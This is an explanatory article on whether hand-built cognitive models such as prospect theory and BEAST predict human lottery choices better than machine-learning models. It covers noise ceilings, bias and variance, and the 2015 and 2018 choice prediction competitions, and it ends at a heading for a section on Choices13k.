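# When hand-structured cognitive models predict human judgments better than neural networks

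## Structured models, flexible learners and how their predictions are scored

A model of human choice predicts which option people will choose, for example between cash and a lottery ticket, two medical treatments, or two answers to a question. Psychologists and economists have built such models since the eighteenth century. Most are *structured models*, in which a theorist writes the formula by hand from an idea of how people decide and leaves only a few numbers to fit to data. A *flexible learner* is a machine learning method, such as a neural network, that uses records of past choices to learn the form of the relation between the options and what people choose. Researchers have compared the two on lottery choices, moral dilemmas and long sequences of decisions, and neither always predicts better. The result depends largely on how many choices the models can learn from and how closely the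 test resembles those choices. The comparison also matters to AI developers because reward models, which score an AI system's outputs, learn from people's choices between outputs.

### One lottery choice

A *lottery*, or gamble, is any option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. Suppose a person can choose between $5 in cash and a lottery with a 5% chance of $100 and a 95% chance of nothing. The lottery also pays $5 on average, so someone who cared only about the average would have no preference between them.

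Expected utility theory, long the standard model in economics, averages the usefulness of money rather than the money itself. Each prize x has a utility u(x), and the value of a lottery is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the prizes. Economists often set u(x) = x^α and fit α to data. An α below 1 means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. With α = 0.88 the cash has a utility of 4.12 and the lottery a utility of 2.88, so the theory predicts that the person takes the cash. Every α below 1 gives the same answer here.

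Real people tend to lean the other way. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between lotteries and sure amounts, and inferred from the choices what each lottery was worth to each student. The median value was $14 for a 5% chance of $100, nearly three times the average payout of $5, and $78 for a 95% chance, well under the average payout of $95. No single α produces both results, since the first requires an α above 1 and the second an α below 1.

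Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first proposed in 1979, changes the formula in two places. Its *value function* measures gains and losses from a reference point, often the person's current position, and makes losses weigh more:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

Its *probability weighting* function replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

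The students' median values were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, and a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.13. That raises the lottery's value to 7.57, against 4.12 for the cash, so the model now predicts that people choose the lottery. The same formula puts the cash worth of the 5% lottery at about $10, compared with the students' median of $14. For the 95% lottery it gives about $77, almost exactly the students' median. (For lotteries with several prizes, the 1992 version weights the chance of doing at least as well as each prize, rather than each prize's own probability.) Other structured models are quite different. In BEAST, for example, people combine a lottery's expected value with a few mentally sampled outcomes.

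A value is not yet a prediction of behaviour, because people who face the same pair of options do not all choose alike. A *choice rule* turns the values of two options into the probability of choosing each. The usual one is the Luce rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce:

P(A) = exp(vA) / (exp(vA) + exp(vB))

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two values, and equal values give each option a probability of one half. For the numbers above, the rule gives the lottery a 97% chance of being chosen under prospect theory and 22% under expected utility. In practice, modellers usually also fit a number that multiplies both values and so sets how closely choices follow them.

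Luce derived the rule from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that, applied to two options, this axiom gives the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rate competitors from match results. Ernst Zermelo published the model for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

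The rule itself imposes strong structure. A set of 100 options has 4,950 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own choice rate, but Bradley-Terry computes all of these rates from 99 free parameters. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this simplicity is also a limitation, because the model forces all options into one consistent order and so cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

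A flexible learner starts with none of this structure. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe the usual set-up for lotteries, in which the learner receives 11 numbers encoding the payoffs and probabilities of a pair and predicts the share of people who choose one option. A neural network passes the numbers through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear step, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the recorded choices. A random forest uses many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the space of lotteries into regions. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives the example of separating lotteries with a negative prize from those without one. Each tree predicts the average answer within each region, and the forest averages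 the trees' predictions.

Neither method has a built-in assumption that 5% is a probability or that people like money. Before training, a network's answer to the $5 choice is arbitrary. After enough training, the network can approximate nearly any pattern, including ones no theorist has thought of. A *hybrid* combines a structured model with a flexible learner, for instance by keeping the expected utility formula and using a neural network to learn the shape of u.

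### Scoring a prediction

A flexible learner can come close to memorising the choices it trained on, so its fit to them reveals little about how well it will predict new ones. Researchers therefore set part of the data aside, fit the model on the rest and score it on the held-out part. To use the data more fully, they often split it into, say, ten parts, repeat the procedure with each part held out once and average the ten errors.

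The usual score is the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and observed choice rates. If a model predicts that 70% of people will choose an option and 60% do, the squared error for that problem is 0.10² = 0.01. A lower MSE is better, and squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

Predicting a group's choice rate is a different task from predicting one person's choice. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a model that predicts 60% is exactly right about the group. For one anonymous member, its best prediction is A, which will be wrong 40% of the time. Knowing that person's earlier choices makes the next one nearly certain if tastes are firm, but hardly helps if everyone wavers, and the group rate is the same in both cases. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) scores theories as predictions about one representative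 person and as predictions about a varied population. Expected utility predicts the representative person well in those data, but with parameter values from earlier studies it cannot produce as much variety as the subjects showed.

People also answer the same question differently at different times. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six lotteries on different days, the students' valuations in one session correlated only 0.55 on average with their valuations in another. Any model will therefore make some errors. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach given this unpredictability. For MSE, it is the lowest achievable error. When models predict a group's choice rate, part of the noise comes from sampling. If the true rate is 60% and 25 people each answer once, the expected squared difference between the observed and true rates is 0.6 × 0.4 / 25 = 0.0096, so a model that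 predicted the true rate exactly would still have an MSE of about 0.0096.

Researchers have to estimate the ceiling from data. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) uses a lookup table, which predicts for each lottery the average of other people's answers to it. With many answers per lottery, this comes close to the best possible prediction, but it can't predict anything for a lottery nobody has answered yet. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) sets upper and lower bounds on the ceiling for judgments of how alike faces look. Predicting each participant from the average of all participants gives the upper bound, because that average already includes the answer being predicted, and leaving the participant out of the average gives the lower bound.

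Without a ceiling, an error figure is hard to read. As Fudenberg and colleagues remark, 55% accuracy would be striking for stock prices and very poor for the motion of planets. Their remedy is *completeness*, the share of the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable prediction that a model closes:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

Fudenberg and Liang (2020), in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, compare predictions of the cash values people gave to 25 two-prize lotteries. Predicting that people value each lottery at its expected value gives a mean squared error of 98.32, in squared units of money. Prospect theory reduces this to 64.92, and the lowest achievable error is 61.64. Prospect theory therefore achieves 91% of the possible reduction in error (33.40 of 36.68). Even a neural network with unlimited data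 could have reduced the remaining error by only about 5%.

A high score can still overstate how well a theory describes people. Fudenberg and Liang also fitted the same three-parameter version of prospect theory to 2,000 randomly generated patterns of valuation, and on average its error was only a quarter of the naive guess's. A formula that flexible would have fitted many kinds of people, including kinds that do not exist. A model with few parameters is therefore not always rigid, at least on lotteries this simple.

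Einsiedler draws the parameters from values that earlier studies support, without fitting anything to the new data. Prospect theory then retains 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility retains 85%, and disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of expectations, retains 3%. Some structured models can therefore make useful predictions about a new sample before anyone in it has answered a question, which an untrained network cannot do.

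### Bias, variance and the crossover point

Beyond the noise, a model's error has two sources. *Bias* is error from a formula that cannot take the right shape, such as expected utility when applied to the $14 and the $78. More data do not remove it. *Variance* is error from fitting the model to one particular sample. A different sample would have given a different fit, and these fits differ more for more flexible models. Variance shrinks as the sample grows.

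An invented example shows how the two trade off. Let n be the number of choice problems in the training data, and suppose that the errors above the noise are

structured model: 0.0030 + 0.5/n

flexible learner: 0.0005 + 25/n

The constants are the biases, which set the lowest error each model can reach. This is 0.0030 for the structured model, because its theory is slightly wrong, and 0.0005 for the flexible learner. But the flexible learner has much more to estimate, and its variance is 50 times as large.

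| Training problems (n) | Structured model | Flexible learner |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0055 | 0.1255 |
| 2,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0130 |
| 9,800 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0008 |

With 200 training problems, the flexible learner's error is more than 20 times the structured model's. It is also worse than answering "50%" to every problem, which would give an error of about 0.083 if true choice rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The curves meet at n = 9,800, the *crossover point*, which is the amount of training data above which the flexible learner predicts better. Beyond that point, the structured model gains almost nothing from more data.

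The crossover point equals the difference in the variance terms divided by the difference in bias, here 24.5 / 0.0025 = 9,800 problems. It therefore depends on which two models are compared and changes when either improves. A better theory with a bias of 0.0015 would raise it to 24,500 problems. A hybrid that used enough theory to cut the flexible learner's variance term from 25 to 5 would lower it to 1,800.

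Most of psychology has worked with far less data than any such point requires. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, note that a typical study of decisions uses no more than a few dozen choice problems, while neural networks usually need thousands of data points to improve on theory. On that view, the field's preference for simple models was partly a sensible response to scarce data. The number of answers per problem also matters. A researcher with money for 10,000 answers can put 100 problems to 100 people each or 1,000 problems to ten people each. The first design measures choice rates more precisely, while the second covers a wider range of problems. Reichman and colleagues regard the best balance as an open question.

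Researchers have long known that a cruder model can predict better. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that formulas giving equal weight to a few sensible predictors often forecast outcomes such as students' grades about as well as formulas with fitted weights, and sometimes better. In 2009 Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used bias and variance to explain similar successes of rules of thumb. For example, a person guessing which of two cities is larger might use the first clue that separates them and ignore the rest. When there are few examples to learn from, that rule can predict better than statistical methods that weigh every clue. These rules forecast facts about the world rather than people's choices, but bias and variance affect both kinds of prediction in the same way.

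### New cases and cases of a new kind

Everything so far assumes that the test problems come from the same source as the training problems. If a researcher generates 10,000 lotteries with one procedure and holds out 1,000 at random, the held-out lotteries are new to the model but similar to the ones it was trained on. Users of a model often want to predict choices about larger sums, in another country, or next year.

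Fudenberg and colleagues separate any choice dataset into the problems experimenters pick and the way people respond to each. An *input shift* is a change in the problems or other items people judge, such as two written answers to a question, while people's reactions to each item stay the same. For example, a model trained on prizes up to $100 might be tested on prizes of $10,000. A *response shift* is a change in how people react to the same problems, as when the same lotteries are given to a more cautious population.

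Whether a change counts as an input shift or as a change in how people respond depends on which variables the data include. Suppose the wording of a lottery affects choices. If the model's inputs include the wording, new wording is an input shift. If they include only prizes and probabilities, the problems look the same and people seem to respond to them differently.

A crossover point measured on held-out problems from the same source may not hold when the inputs shift, because more training data of the original kind may not improve predictions on the new kind. For example, if the random forest is trained on prizes of at most $100, its trees have no splits above $100, so it makes the same prediction for a $10,000 prize as for a $100 prize. Training it on another million small lotteries would not change that. Prospect theory's value function does specify how value keeps rising above $100,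 though it may be wrong.

In the invented example, suppose that on the new lotteries the structured model's constant rises from 0.0030 to 0.0060 and the flexible learner's from 0.0005 to 0.0200, with the variance terms as before. The structured model then predicts better at every n. But if the theory fails badly at high stakes and the structured model's constant rises to 0.0300 instead, the flexible learner overtakes it at 2,450 problems, sooner than in the original test. The outcome depends on whether the hand-written form still holds outside the range of the training data. Liang reports one case in which economic models of risk predicted better than black-box methods when the training and test lotteries differed.

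Under response shift, the old choices mislead both kinds of model. If the new population differs only in its parameters, say with a λ of 3 instead of 2.25, a structured model has the advantage because a small new sample is enough to refit it. In the invented example, 200 newly answered problems bring its error back to 0.0055, while a flexible learner retrained from scratch needs thousands of them. If the new population decides in a way that the formula cannot express, refitting λ will not remove the structured model's bias, however much new data is collected.

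## The choice prediction competitions of 2015 and 2018

Two public competitions, in 2015 and 2018, tested structured models and flexible learners on lottery problems that no entrant had seen. Entrants had 90 problems to learn from in 2015 and 210 in 2018, far fewer than a neural network usually needs. Variants of one structured model, BEAST, took the top 12 places in 2015. A hybrid that used BEAST's predictions won in 2018, and a purely behavioural model came second with almost the same score.

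The competitions grew out of a complaint that theories of choice were too narrow. Psychologists have documented many *anomalies*, patterns in which people depart from choosing the option with the higher average payout, and have often written a separate model for each group of them. The economist Alvin Roth suggested that such papers should come with a toll-free phone number so that readers could ask when the model applies. The 1979 version of prospect theory, for example, covers one-off choices between lotteries with at most two non-zero prizes. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) reported separate contests for people who read a description of each lottery and people who learned from experience, and the best models in the two settings had little in common. This left open how to predict the choices of people who have both kinds of information, such as a driver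 who knows the fine for speeding and remembers how often the police have imposed it.

### One space of lottery problems

To close the gap, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, put all these choices into a single space of problems, each defined by 11 settings. Option A pays either a high or a low prize, and three settings specify the two prizes and the probability of the high one. Five settings describe option B, which can have up to ten outcomes. The other three determine whether the two options' payoffs are correlated, whether the screen hides option B's probabilities, and whether people see the results of their choices.

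Students at two Israeli universities, the Technion and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, faced each problem 25 times. They made the first five choices from the description alone. After the sixth and every later choice, the screen also showed what each option had just paid, including the one they had turned down. The description stayed on the screen, so in most problems the feedback added no information. Each student made 750 choices, and the experimenters paid out one, picked at random, in real money. A model had to predict the share of students choosing option B in each of five blocks of five choices.

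The experimenters chose 30 of the problems by hand to reproduce 14 classic anomalies. Ten of these appear when people have only a description of the options. People favour certain gains (the Allais paradox), take more risks with losses than with gains, and overweight rare events. They turn down even bets on large sums, but not on small ones. They will pay little for a lottery with a tiny chance of an enormous prize (the St Petersburg paradox), and they avoid unknown odds (the Ellsberg paradox). They also take more risks for a chance to break even, take fewer when only the safe option guarantees a gain, and prefer a prize that is split into several slightly different ones. The other four appear with feedback. People then underweight rare events, take more risks with gains than with losses, choose more randomly when payoffs vary widely, and choose better when the two options' payoffs rise and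 fall together.

The table gives the share of students who chose the second option in some of these problems, with amounts in shekels.

| Choice | First block, no feedback | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for sure, or 4 with probability 0.8 | 42% | 65% |
| 3 with probability 0.25, or 4 with probability 0.2 | 61% | 62% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or lose 4 with probability 0.8 | 49% | 36% |
| 2 for sure, or 101 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise | 55% | 42% |
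| Nothing, or an even chance of winning or losing 50 | 34% | 38% |
| 10 with probability 0.5, or 10 with an unknown probability | 37% | 51% |

The first two rows show the Allais paradox. The second problem divides both probabilities in the first by four. Under expected utility theory this should not change people's choices, but the share choosing the larger prize rises from 42% to 61%. By the last block the difference has nearly disappeared. Most of the anomalies were weaker than in the original studies. For example, when Kahneman and Tversky posed the first problem in 1979, with imaginary prizes of 3,000 and 4,000, only 20% chose the larger prize.

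Erev and his co-organisers then drew 60 more training problems at random from the same space, for a total of 90, and another 60 for the test. With five blocks per problem, a model in 2015 therefore had 450 choice rates to learn from and 300 to predict. According to the organisers, the 2018 competition had 210 training problems and 60 more for the test. Some later papers give different counts. For example, *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) includes the test problems in the totals of 90 and 210, with 30 for testing in 2015 and 90 in 2018.

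The organisers announced the competition in January 2015, ran the test experiment in April, and released its problems and results only after entries closed in May. Entrants submitted a computer program, so they could not adjust their predictions once they saw the problems. The program had to reproduce all 14 anomalies and come with a description of at most 1,500 words from which another modeller could rebuild it.

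### How BEAST makes a prediction

BEAST was the organisers' own model, which they published as the one to beat. It simulates many imaginary people, or agents, and predicts the share of them who choose each option. An agent prefers option A to option B if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the agent's best estimate of an option's expected value. ST is the average of a few outcomes the agent imagines for that option, using what the organisers call sampling tools. The last term, e, is random noise with mean zero. It disappears when one option is plainly better, as in a choice between 2 for sure and 3 for sure.

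The formula has no value function and no probability weighting. If the agent knows the probabilities, the best estimate is the expected value. If the agent doesn't know option B's probabilities, it averages two guesses at B's value. One guess is that B is worth as much as A, and the other is what B would be worth if all its outcomes were equally likely. The agent then shifts the average slightly towards B's worst outcome.

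To get ST, the agent imagines between one and three pairs of outcomes, and for each pair picks one of four tools at random.

The *unbiased* tool draws outcomes using their real probabilities. Before feedback, the agent picks a random level of luck between 0 and 1 and imagines what each option would pay at that level. After feedback, the agent recalls what both options paid in one earlier round. An agent who relies on a few such draws will tend to pick the option that does better most of the time, even if it occasionally does much worse. Erev and colleagues describe this as minimising immediate regret.

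The other three tools are biased. The *equal-weighting* tool ignores the probabilities and treats every outcome as equally likely. The *sign* tool distinguishes only between gains, losses and zero. It replaces every gain with the range between the best and worst payoffs in the problem, and every loss with the negative of that number. The *worst-outcome* tool, which the organisers call contingent pessimism, assumes that each option will give its worst outcome. It does this only if the problem offers a possible gain and the two worst outcomes are not too similar. Otherwise, it works like the equal-weighting tool.

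The choice between 3 for sure and 4 with probability 0.8 shows how the parts pull against each other.

| Part of BEAST | Sure 3 | 4 with probability 0.8 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3 | 3.2 | Gamble |
| Unbiased tool | 3 | 4 in 80% of draws, otherwise 0 | Gamble, in 80% of draws |
| Equal-weighting tool | 3 | 4 or 0 equally often, so 2 on average | Sure 3, on average |
| Sign tool | 4 | 4 in 80% of draws, otherwise 0 | Sure 3, or a tie |
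| Worst-outcome tool | 3 | 0 | Sure 3 |

Suppose the agent imagines one pair of outcomes, 3 for the sure option and 0 for the gamble. The sum is then (3 − 3.2) + (3 − 0) + e = 2.8 + e, so the agent takes the sure 3 unless the noise is below −2.8. If the agent instead imagines the gamble yielding 4, the sum is −1.2 + e, and the agent usually gambles.

Feedback changes how often the agent uses each tool. The probability of using one of the three biased tools is

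P(bias) = β / (β + 1 + t^θ)

where t is the number of rounds of feedback so far, β sets the initial bias and θ sets how fast it fades. The three biased tools share this probability equally. Take an agent with β = 1.3 and θ = 0.5 who imagines a single pair each time and whose noise has a standard deviation of 2. Before feedback, the agent uses a biased tool 57% of the time and has a 43% chance of choosing the gamble. At the 25th choice, after 19 rounds of feedback, these figures are 20% and 54%. The students moved in the same direction but further, from 42% in the first block to 65% in the last.

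BEAST averages the estimates its tools produce, whereas many models of rules of thumb treat each rule as a vote for one option. The organisers chose averaging because the students were sensitive to the size of a mistake. In one problem, a gamble paid more than the safe option 90% of the time but was worth 3 shekels less on average, and in the last block 21% of students took it. In another, the gamble paid more 60% of the time but was worth 1 shekel less on average, and 50% took it. A simple vote would not distinguish the two problems, since the same tool favours the gamble in both.

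BEAST has six parameters, which limit how much its agents can differ from each other. The organisers searched for the values that best fitted the 450 training choice rates while still reproducing all 14 anomalies. They admitted that some details of the model's tools were added after the fact. BEAST also models groups, and it does not reproduce how consistently individuals choose. Students repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before feedback and 83% of the time after it, whereas BEAST's agents do so less than 65% of the time.

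### What happened in 2015

Fifty-three teams registered and 25 submitted a model. Fourteen modified BEAST, three modified prospect theory, seven relied on machine learning or other statistical methods, and one used a theory of how people remember past cases. The BEAST variants took the top 12 places, and four of the seven statistical entries came last.

Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen won with a small change to BEAST. When option B has many outcomes or unknown odds, their version lowers the predicted share of people choosing B by a few percentage points if B's main prize is far from A's lowest payoff, and raises it if the two are close. Its MSE on the test problems was 0.0089, against 0.0098 for BEAST, a difference that was not statistically significant. BEAST's error on its own training problems had been 0.0073, so it was somewhat less accurate on new problems.

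The best machine learning entry came 13th. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*. They used a support vector machine, a method that predicts new cases from their similarity to training cases, and gave it theory-based inputs, including each option's value under prospect theory and several quantities taken from BEAST. Its error was 0.0074 on the training problems, close to BEAST's, but 0.0124 on the test problems. This is what variance would be expected to produce, since the two models fit the same 90 training problems about equally well but the more flexible one did worse on the 60 test problems.

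After the competition, Plonsky, Erev and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Forest*, used the same training and test problems to find out what the learners had lacked. They trained random forests, neural networks, support vector machines and a method that predicts from the most similar training problems, and varied the inputs. The raw inputs were the 11 settings that define a problem. A second set contained four simple differences between the options, in expected value, spread, worst outcome and best outcome. A third contained 13 quantities based on BEAST's mechanisms, such as how much more often one option pays more than the other. All models also received the block number. The table shows test errors as MSE × 100.

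| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every problem | None | 7.62 |
| Neural network | Raw | 7.39 |
| Random forest | Raw | 6.13 |
| Support vector machine | Raw | 5.52 |
| Neural network | Four simple comparisons | 1.75 |
| Random forest | Raw and simple | 1.42 |
| BEAST | Its own formula | 0.99 |
| Competition winner | Its own formula | 0.88 |
| Random forest | Raw, simple and theory-based | 0.87 |
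| Random forest | All of these and BEAST's prediction | 0.70 |

The neural network in the table had three hidden units, and with raw inputs it did barely better than answering 50% every time. Larger networks did worse. Most of the network's disadvantage came from lacking four simple comparisons rather than from lacking psychology. Adding those comparisons cut its error from 7.39 to 1.75. Without them, a network has to learn from 90 problems to multiply each prize by its probability, add up the results and subtract one option's total from the other's, which a person who knows what a lottery is would not have to learn from data. The value of the psychology is easier to see in the random forest's results, where adding the theory-based inputs reduced the error from 1.42 to 0.87.

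The neural networks remained poor even with the theory-based inputs, and none got below 1.62. They had at most 12 hidden units and used a standard package's default settings. Plonsky, Erev and colleagues report similar results with tuned settings, but these tests say little about what a larger, carefully trained network could do with the same problems. (Bourgin and colleagues later got much better results from a network that they had first trained to imitate BEAST.)

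Erev and colleagues also used the random forest to test BEAST's ingredients one at a time. With only the 13 theory-based inputs, the forest's error was 0.98. Without the estimates of expected value, the error rose to 1.68, and without the measures of which option pays more often, it rose to 1.55. Removing the inputs for any one of the three biased tools raised the error only to between 1.04 and 1.11. Removing all three sets raised it to 1.62, so the biases matter but can partly substitute for each other.

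The last two rows of the table need caution because the 2015 entrants had to predict the test results without seeing them, while Plonsky, Erev and colleagues already had the results and tried 66 combinations of algorithm and inputs. The best of so many scores will be partly luck. The improvement from 0.99 to 0.70 was statistically significant, but a fair test of their method, Psychological Forest, needed new problems.

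### The 2018 competition

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the second competition, which used a slightly larger space of problems in which option A, too, could have up to ten outcomes. Entrants received the 150 problems from 2015 and 60 new ones to train on. The organisers ran the experiment on 60 separate test problems in June and July 2018 and again withheld the results until entries had closed. Over both competitions, 926 people made 694,500 choices.

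The organisers published two models to beat, an updated BEAST and Psychological Forest. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted models. Seven of the submissions were hybrids, all of which used the predictions of BEAST or a closely related model. Only one of the 20 used no behavioural theory.

The winners, David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson, Daniel Reichman, Thomas Griffiths and Stuart Russell, gave Psychological Forest's inputs to a different algorithm, *gradient boosting*. Unlike a random forest, gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time and fits each to the errors left by the trees before it. The winning entry had 978 trees, each at most three splits deep.

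The organisers reported the scores as an *equivalent number of observations* (ENO). This is the number of people you would have to watch face a problem before the average of their choices predicted the next person's choice as well as the model did. A higher ENO is better.

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues define the measure in words, but a formula follows from it. Let s² be the variance between people's choice rates on a problem, averaged over problems, and let N be the number of people whose choices make up each observed rate. An average of n people misses the true rate by s²/n, in squared terms. The model's MSE includes its own miss plus the sampling noise in the observed rates, which is s²/N, so its own miss is MSE − s²/N. The ENO is the n at which the two misses are equal:

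ENO = s² / (MSE − s²/N)

For choices without feedback in 2018, N was 120, and the published scores are consistent with an s² of about 0.135. An MSE of 0.0100 then gives 0.135 / (0.0100 − 0.0011), or about 15 people.

The formula also gives an estimate of the noise ceiling in 2015, when 80 people faced each test problem. Erev and colleagues report an ENO of 12.07 for BEAST and 13.51 for the winner, and both figures imply an s² of about 0.103. Even a perfect model would therefore have had an error of about 0.13 on the scale of the table above. Using that estimate and a naive guess of 50%, BEAST's completeness was 89%, compared with 92% for the random forest with BEAST's prediction and 3% for the neural network with raw inputs.

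In 2018 the winning hybrid had an ENO of 23.7. The runner-up, a purely behavioural model based heavily on BEAST, had 22.7 and was one of 14 entries that did not differ significantly from the winner. The entry without any behavioural theory came 16th with an ENO of 15.2, significantly behind the winner.

The ranking is therefore good evidence that BEAST-like models were hard to beat with 210 training problems, but weak evidence that adding machine learning to them helped. It is also weak evidence about flexible learners in general, because only one team entered without using theory. That team's score was respectable, since its predictions for a new problem were about as accurate as the average choices of 15 people observed facing that problem.

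In a second track of the 2018 competition, entrants predicted the choices of individuals. They had 625 choices by each of 30 people, spread over 25 problems, and had to predict the same people's choices in five more. For those five problems they also had the choices of at least 90 other people. None of the 12 entries predicted better than assuming that each person would choose like the average person, and the winning entry was little more than a careful way to calculate that average. Hundreds of earlier choices by the same person therefore added little that these methods could use, whether or not they started from theory. Similarly, in the 2015 data, a student who showed one anomaly was usually not much more likely to show another. The correlation between the Allais pattern and overweighting rare events, for example, was 0.0008.

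### Ingredients and finished predictions

Psychological Forest and the winning hybrid both used theory in two forms, which Plonsky, Apel and colleagues call *insights* and *foresights*. An insight is an ingredient of a prediction, such as the difference between the options' worst outcomes, and a foresight is the complete numerical prediction of a model such as BEAST. A learner that has the insights might seem not to need a foresight, since it can learn from the data how to combine them.

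An older study gave some support for that view by showing that medical experts could identify relevant features but were poor at combining them. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to rate features of biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and to predict how long each patient would survive. A statistical formula that combined the ratings predicted survival far better than the pathologists did, and adding their overall predictions to the formula did not always improve it.

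Plonsky, Apel and colleagues tested whether the same was true of theories of choice. They trained the winning algorithm and a random forest on the 2018 training problems in three ways: with all the inputs, without BEAST's prediction, and with BEAST's prediction but none of the ingredients. Both algorithms predicted the test problems best with all the inputs, and some of the reduced versions were much worse.

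The likely reason is that BEAST's prediction already includes many interactions that a learner with 210 examples has too little data to recover reliably. In BEAST, whether the worst outcome matters depends on whether any gain is possible and on how similar the two worst outcomes are, and all the biases fade with feedback at a certain rate. A learner given BEAST's prediction can use its data to correct the errors. It seems to have corrected rather little, since the winner's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's. The organisers point out that, because the two are so close, BEAST's mechanisms can usually explain the hybrid's predictions.

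They repeated the exercise on data from two related earlier competitions about simple economic games, in which people decide how to divide money or whether to trust each other. In both, a random forest given a behavioural model's ingredients and its predictions did better than the behavioural model alone or a forest given only one of those two kinds of input. In one competition, it also beat every model originally entered.

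### BEAST against prospect theory

The usefulness of a model's final prediction depends on the theory behind it. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues compared BEAST with older models on the problems those models address, which have known probabilities and no feedback. They used 182 of these problems for training and 48 for testing. They scored each model alone, then gave its predictions to a random forest along with the raw description of each problem.

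| Model | ENO alone | ENO as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory with a choice rule | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Prospect theory without a choice rule | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.57 | 3.72 |

In the decision by sampling model, people compare each amount and probability with others that come to mind and keep count of which option wins more comparisons. In the priority heuristic, people check the worst outcomes first and consider other features only if those outcomes do not decide the choice.

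The second and third rows show how much a choice rule matters. Without one, prospect theory predicts that everybody picks the option with the higher value, so its prediction is always 0% or 100% and is about as useful as observing one person's choice. A random forest can correct much of this error by learning that when the theory predicts 100%, the actual figure is usually closer to 70%, but it can't fix a theory that ranks the problems wrongly. Even with a random forest, prospect theory reached only half the score of BEAST alone.

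The fitted parameters may explain this. The version of prospect theory that best fit these problems had an α of 0.91 and a loss aversion λ of 1.14, compared with a median λ of 2.25 among Tversky and Kahneman's students. Its probability weights were also closer to the true probabilities. Fitting the theory to a broad sample of lotteries thus removed much of what distinguishes it from expected value. BEAST starts from expected value and adds its biases separately, so it can have a strong bias in one kind of problem and almost none in another.

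Some of BEAST's advantage may not come from its psychological assumptions. In this comparison, prospect theory used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas BEAST simulates a population whose members differ. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues also fitted BEAST to all the training data, including choices with feedback and with unknown odds, but fitted the other models only to the 182 problems. The organisers nevertheless expected BEAST to be at a disadvantage on these problems, because its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback. A version of prospect theory with varied agents would make the comparison fairer, though it would have to predict much better than the version tested to match BEAST.

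### Did the organisers' roles favour their model?

Erev, Ert and Plonsky wrote BEAST, chose the space of problems, ran the experiments and set the rules, and several features of the design suited their model. Four of the five blocks came with feedback, a subject that Erev had studied for years and that prospect theory was never meant to cover. The organisers chose the dimensions of the space so that the 14 anomalies would appear in it, and they built BEAST to reproduce the same 14. They also posted BEAST as their example of an acceptable entry, which made modifying it an easy way to take part. Fourteen of the 25 entrants in 2015 started from BEAST, so the fact that its variants took the top 12 places is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears.

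The organisers' procedure for drawing random problems typically produces two options whose expected values differ by several shekels, and a model that relies heavily on expected value will do well on these problems. Researchers who study anomalies tend to pick options with nearly equal expected values, because biases show up best there. BEAST's lead over prospect theory might be smaller on such problems.

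In the organisers' favour, they published BEAST before they ran the test experiment, and in 2015 they fixed the procedure for drawing the test problems in advance. Anybody could enter and use the same training data. Twenty-five teams tried to improve on BEAST in 2015, and the best team's improvement could have been due to chance. Another 28 teams registered but never submitted, possibly because they could not find a model that worked. The requirement to reproduce the anomalies did not decide the result, since the four entries that failed it would have ranked low anyway. BEAST also did twice as well as prospect theory on choices without feedback, where the organisers had expected it to be at a disadvantage.

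These replies deal well with the suspicion that BEAST merely fitted data its authors had already seen. They do less to answer the worry about the space of problems, because in both years the test problems came from much the same procedure as most of the training problems. The participants also came from the same two universities. The competitions therefore measured prediction without any deliberate input shift or response shift, and Erev and colleagues warn against generalising from Israeli undergraduates to everyone else.

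## Choices13k: what changed with 13,000 lottery problems

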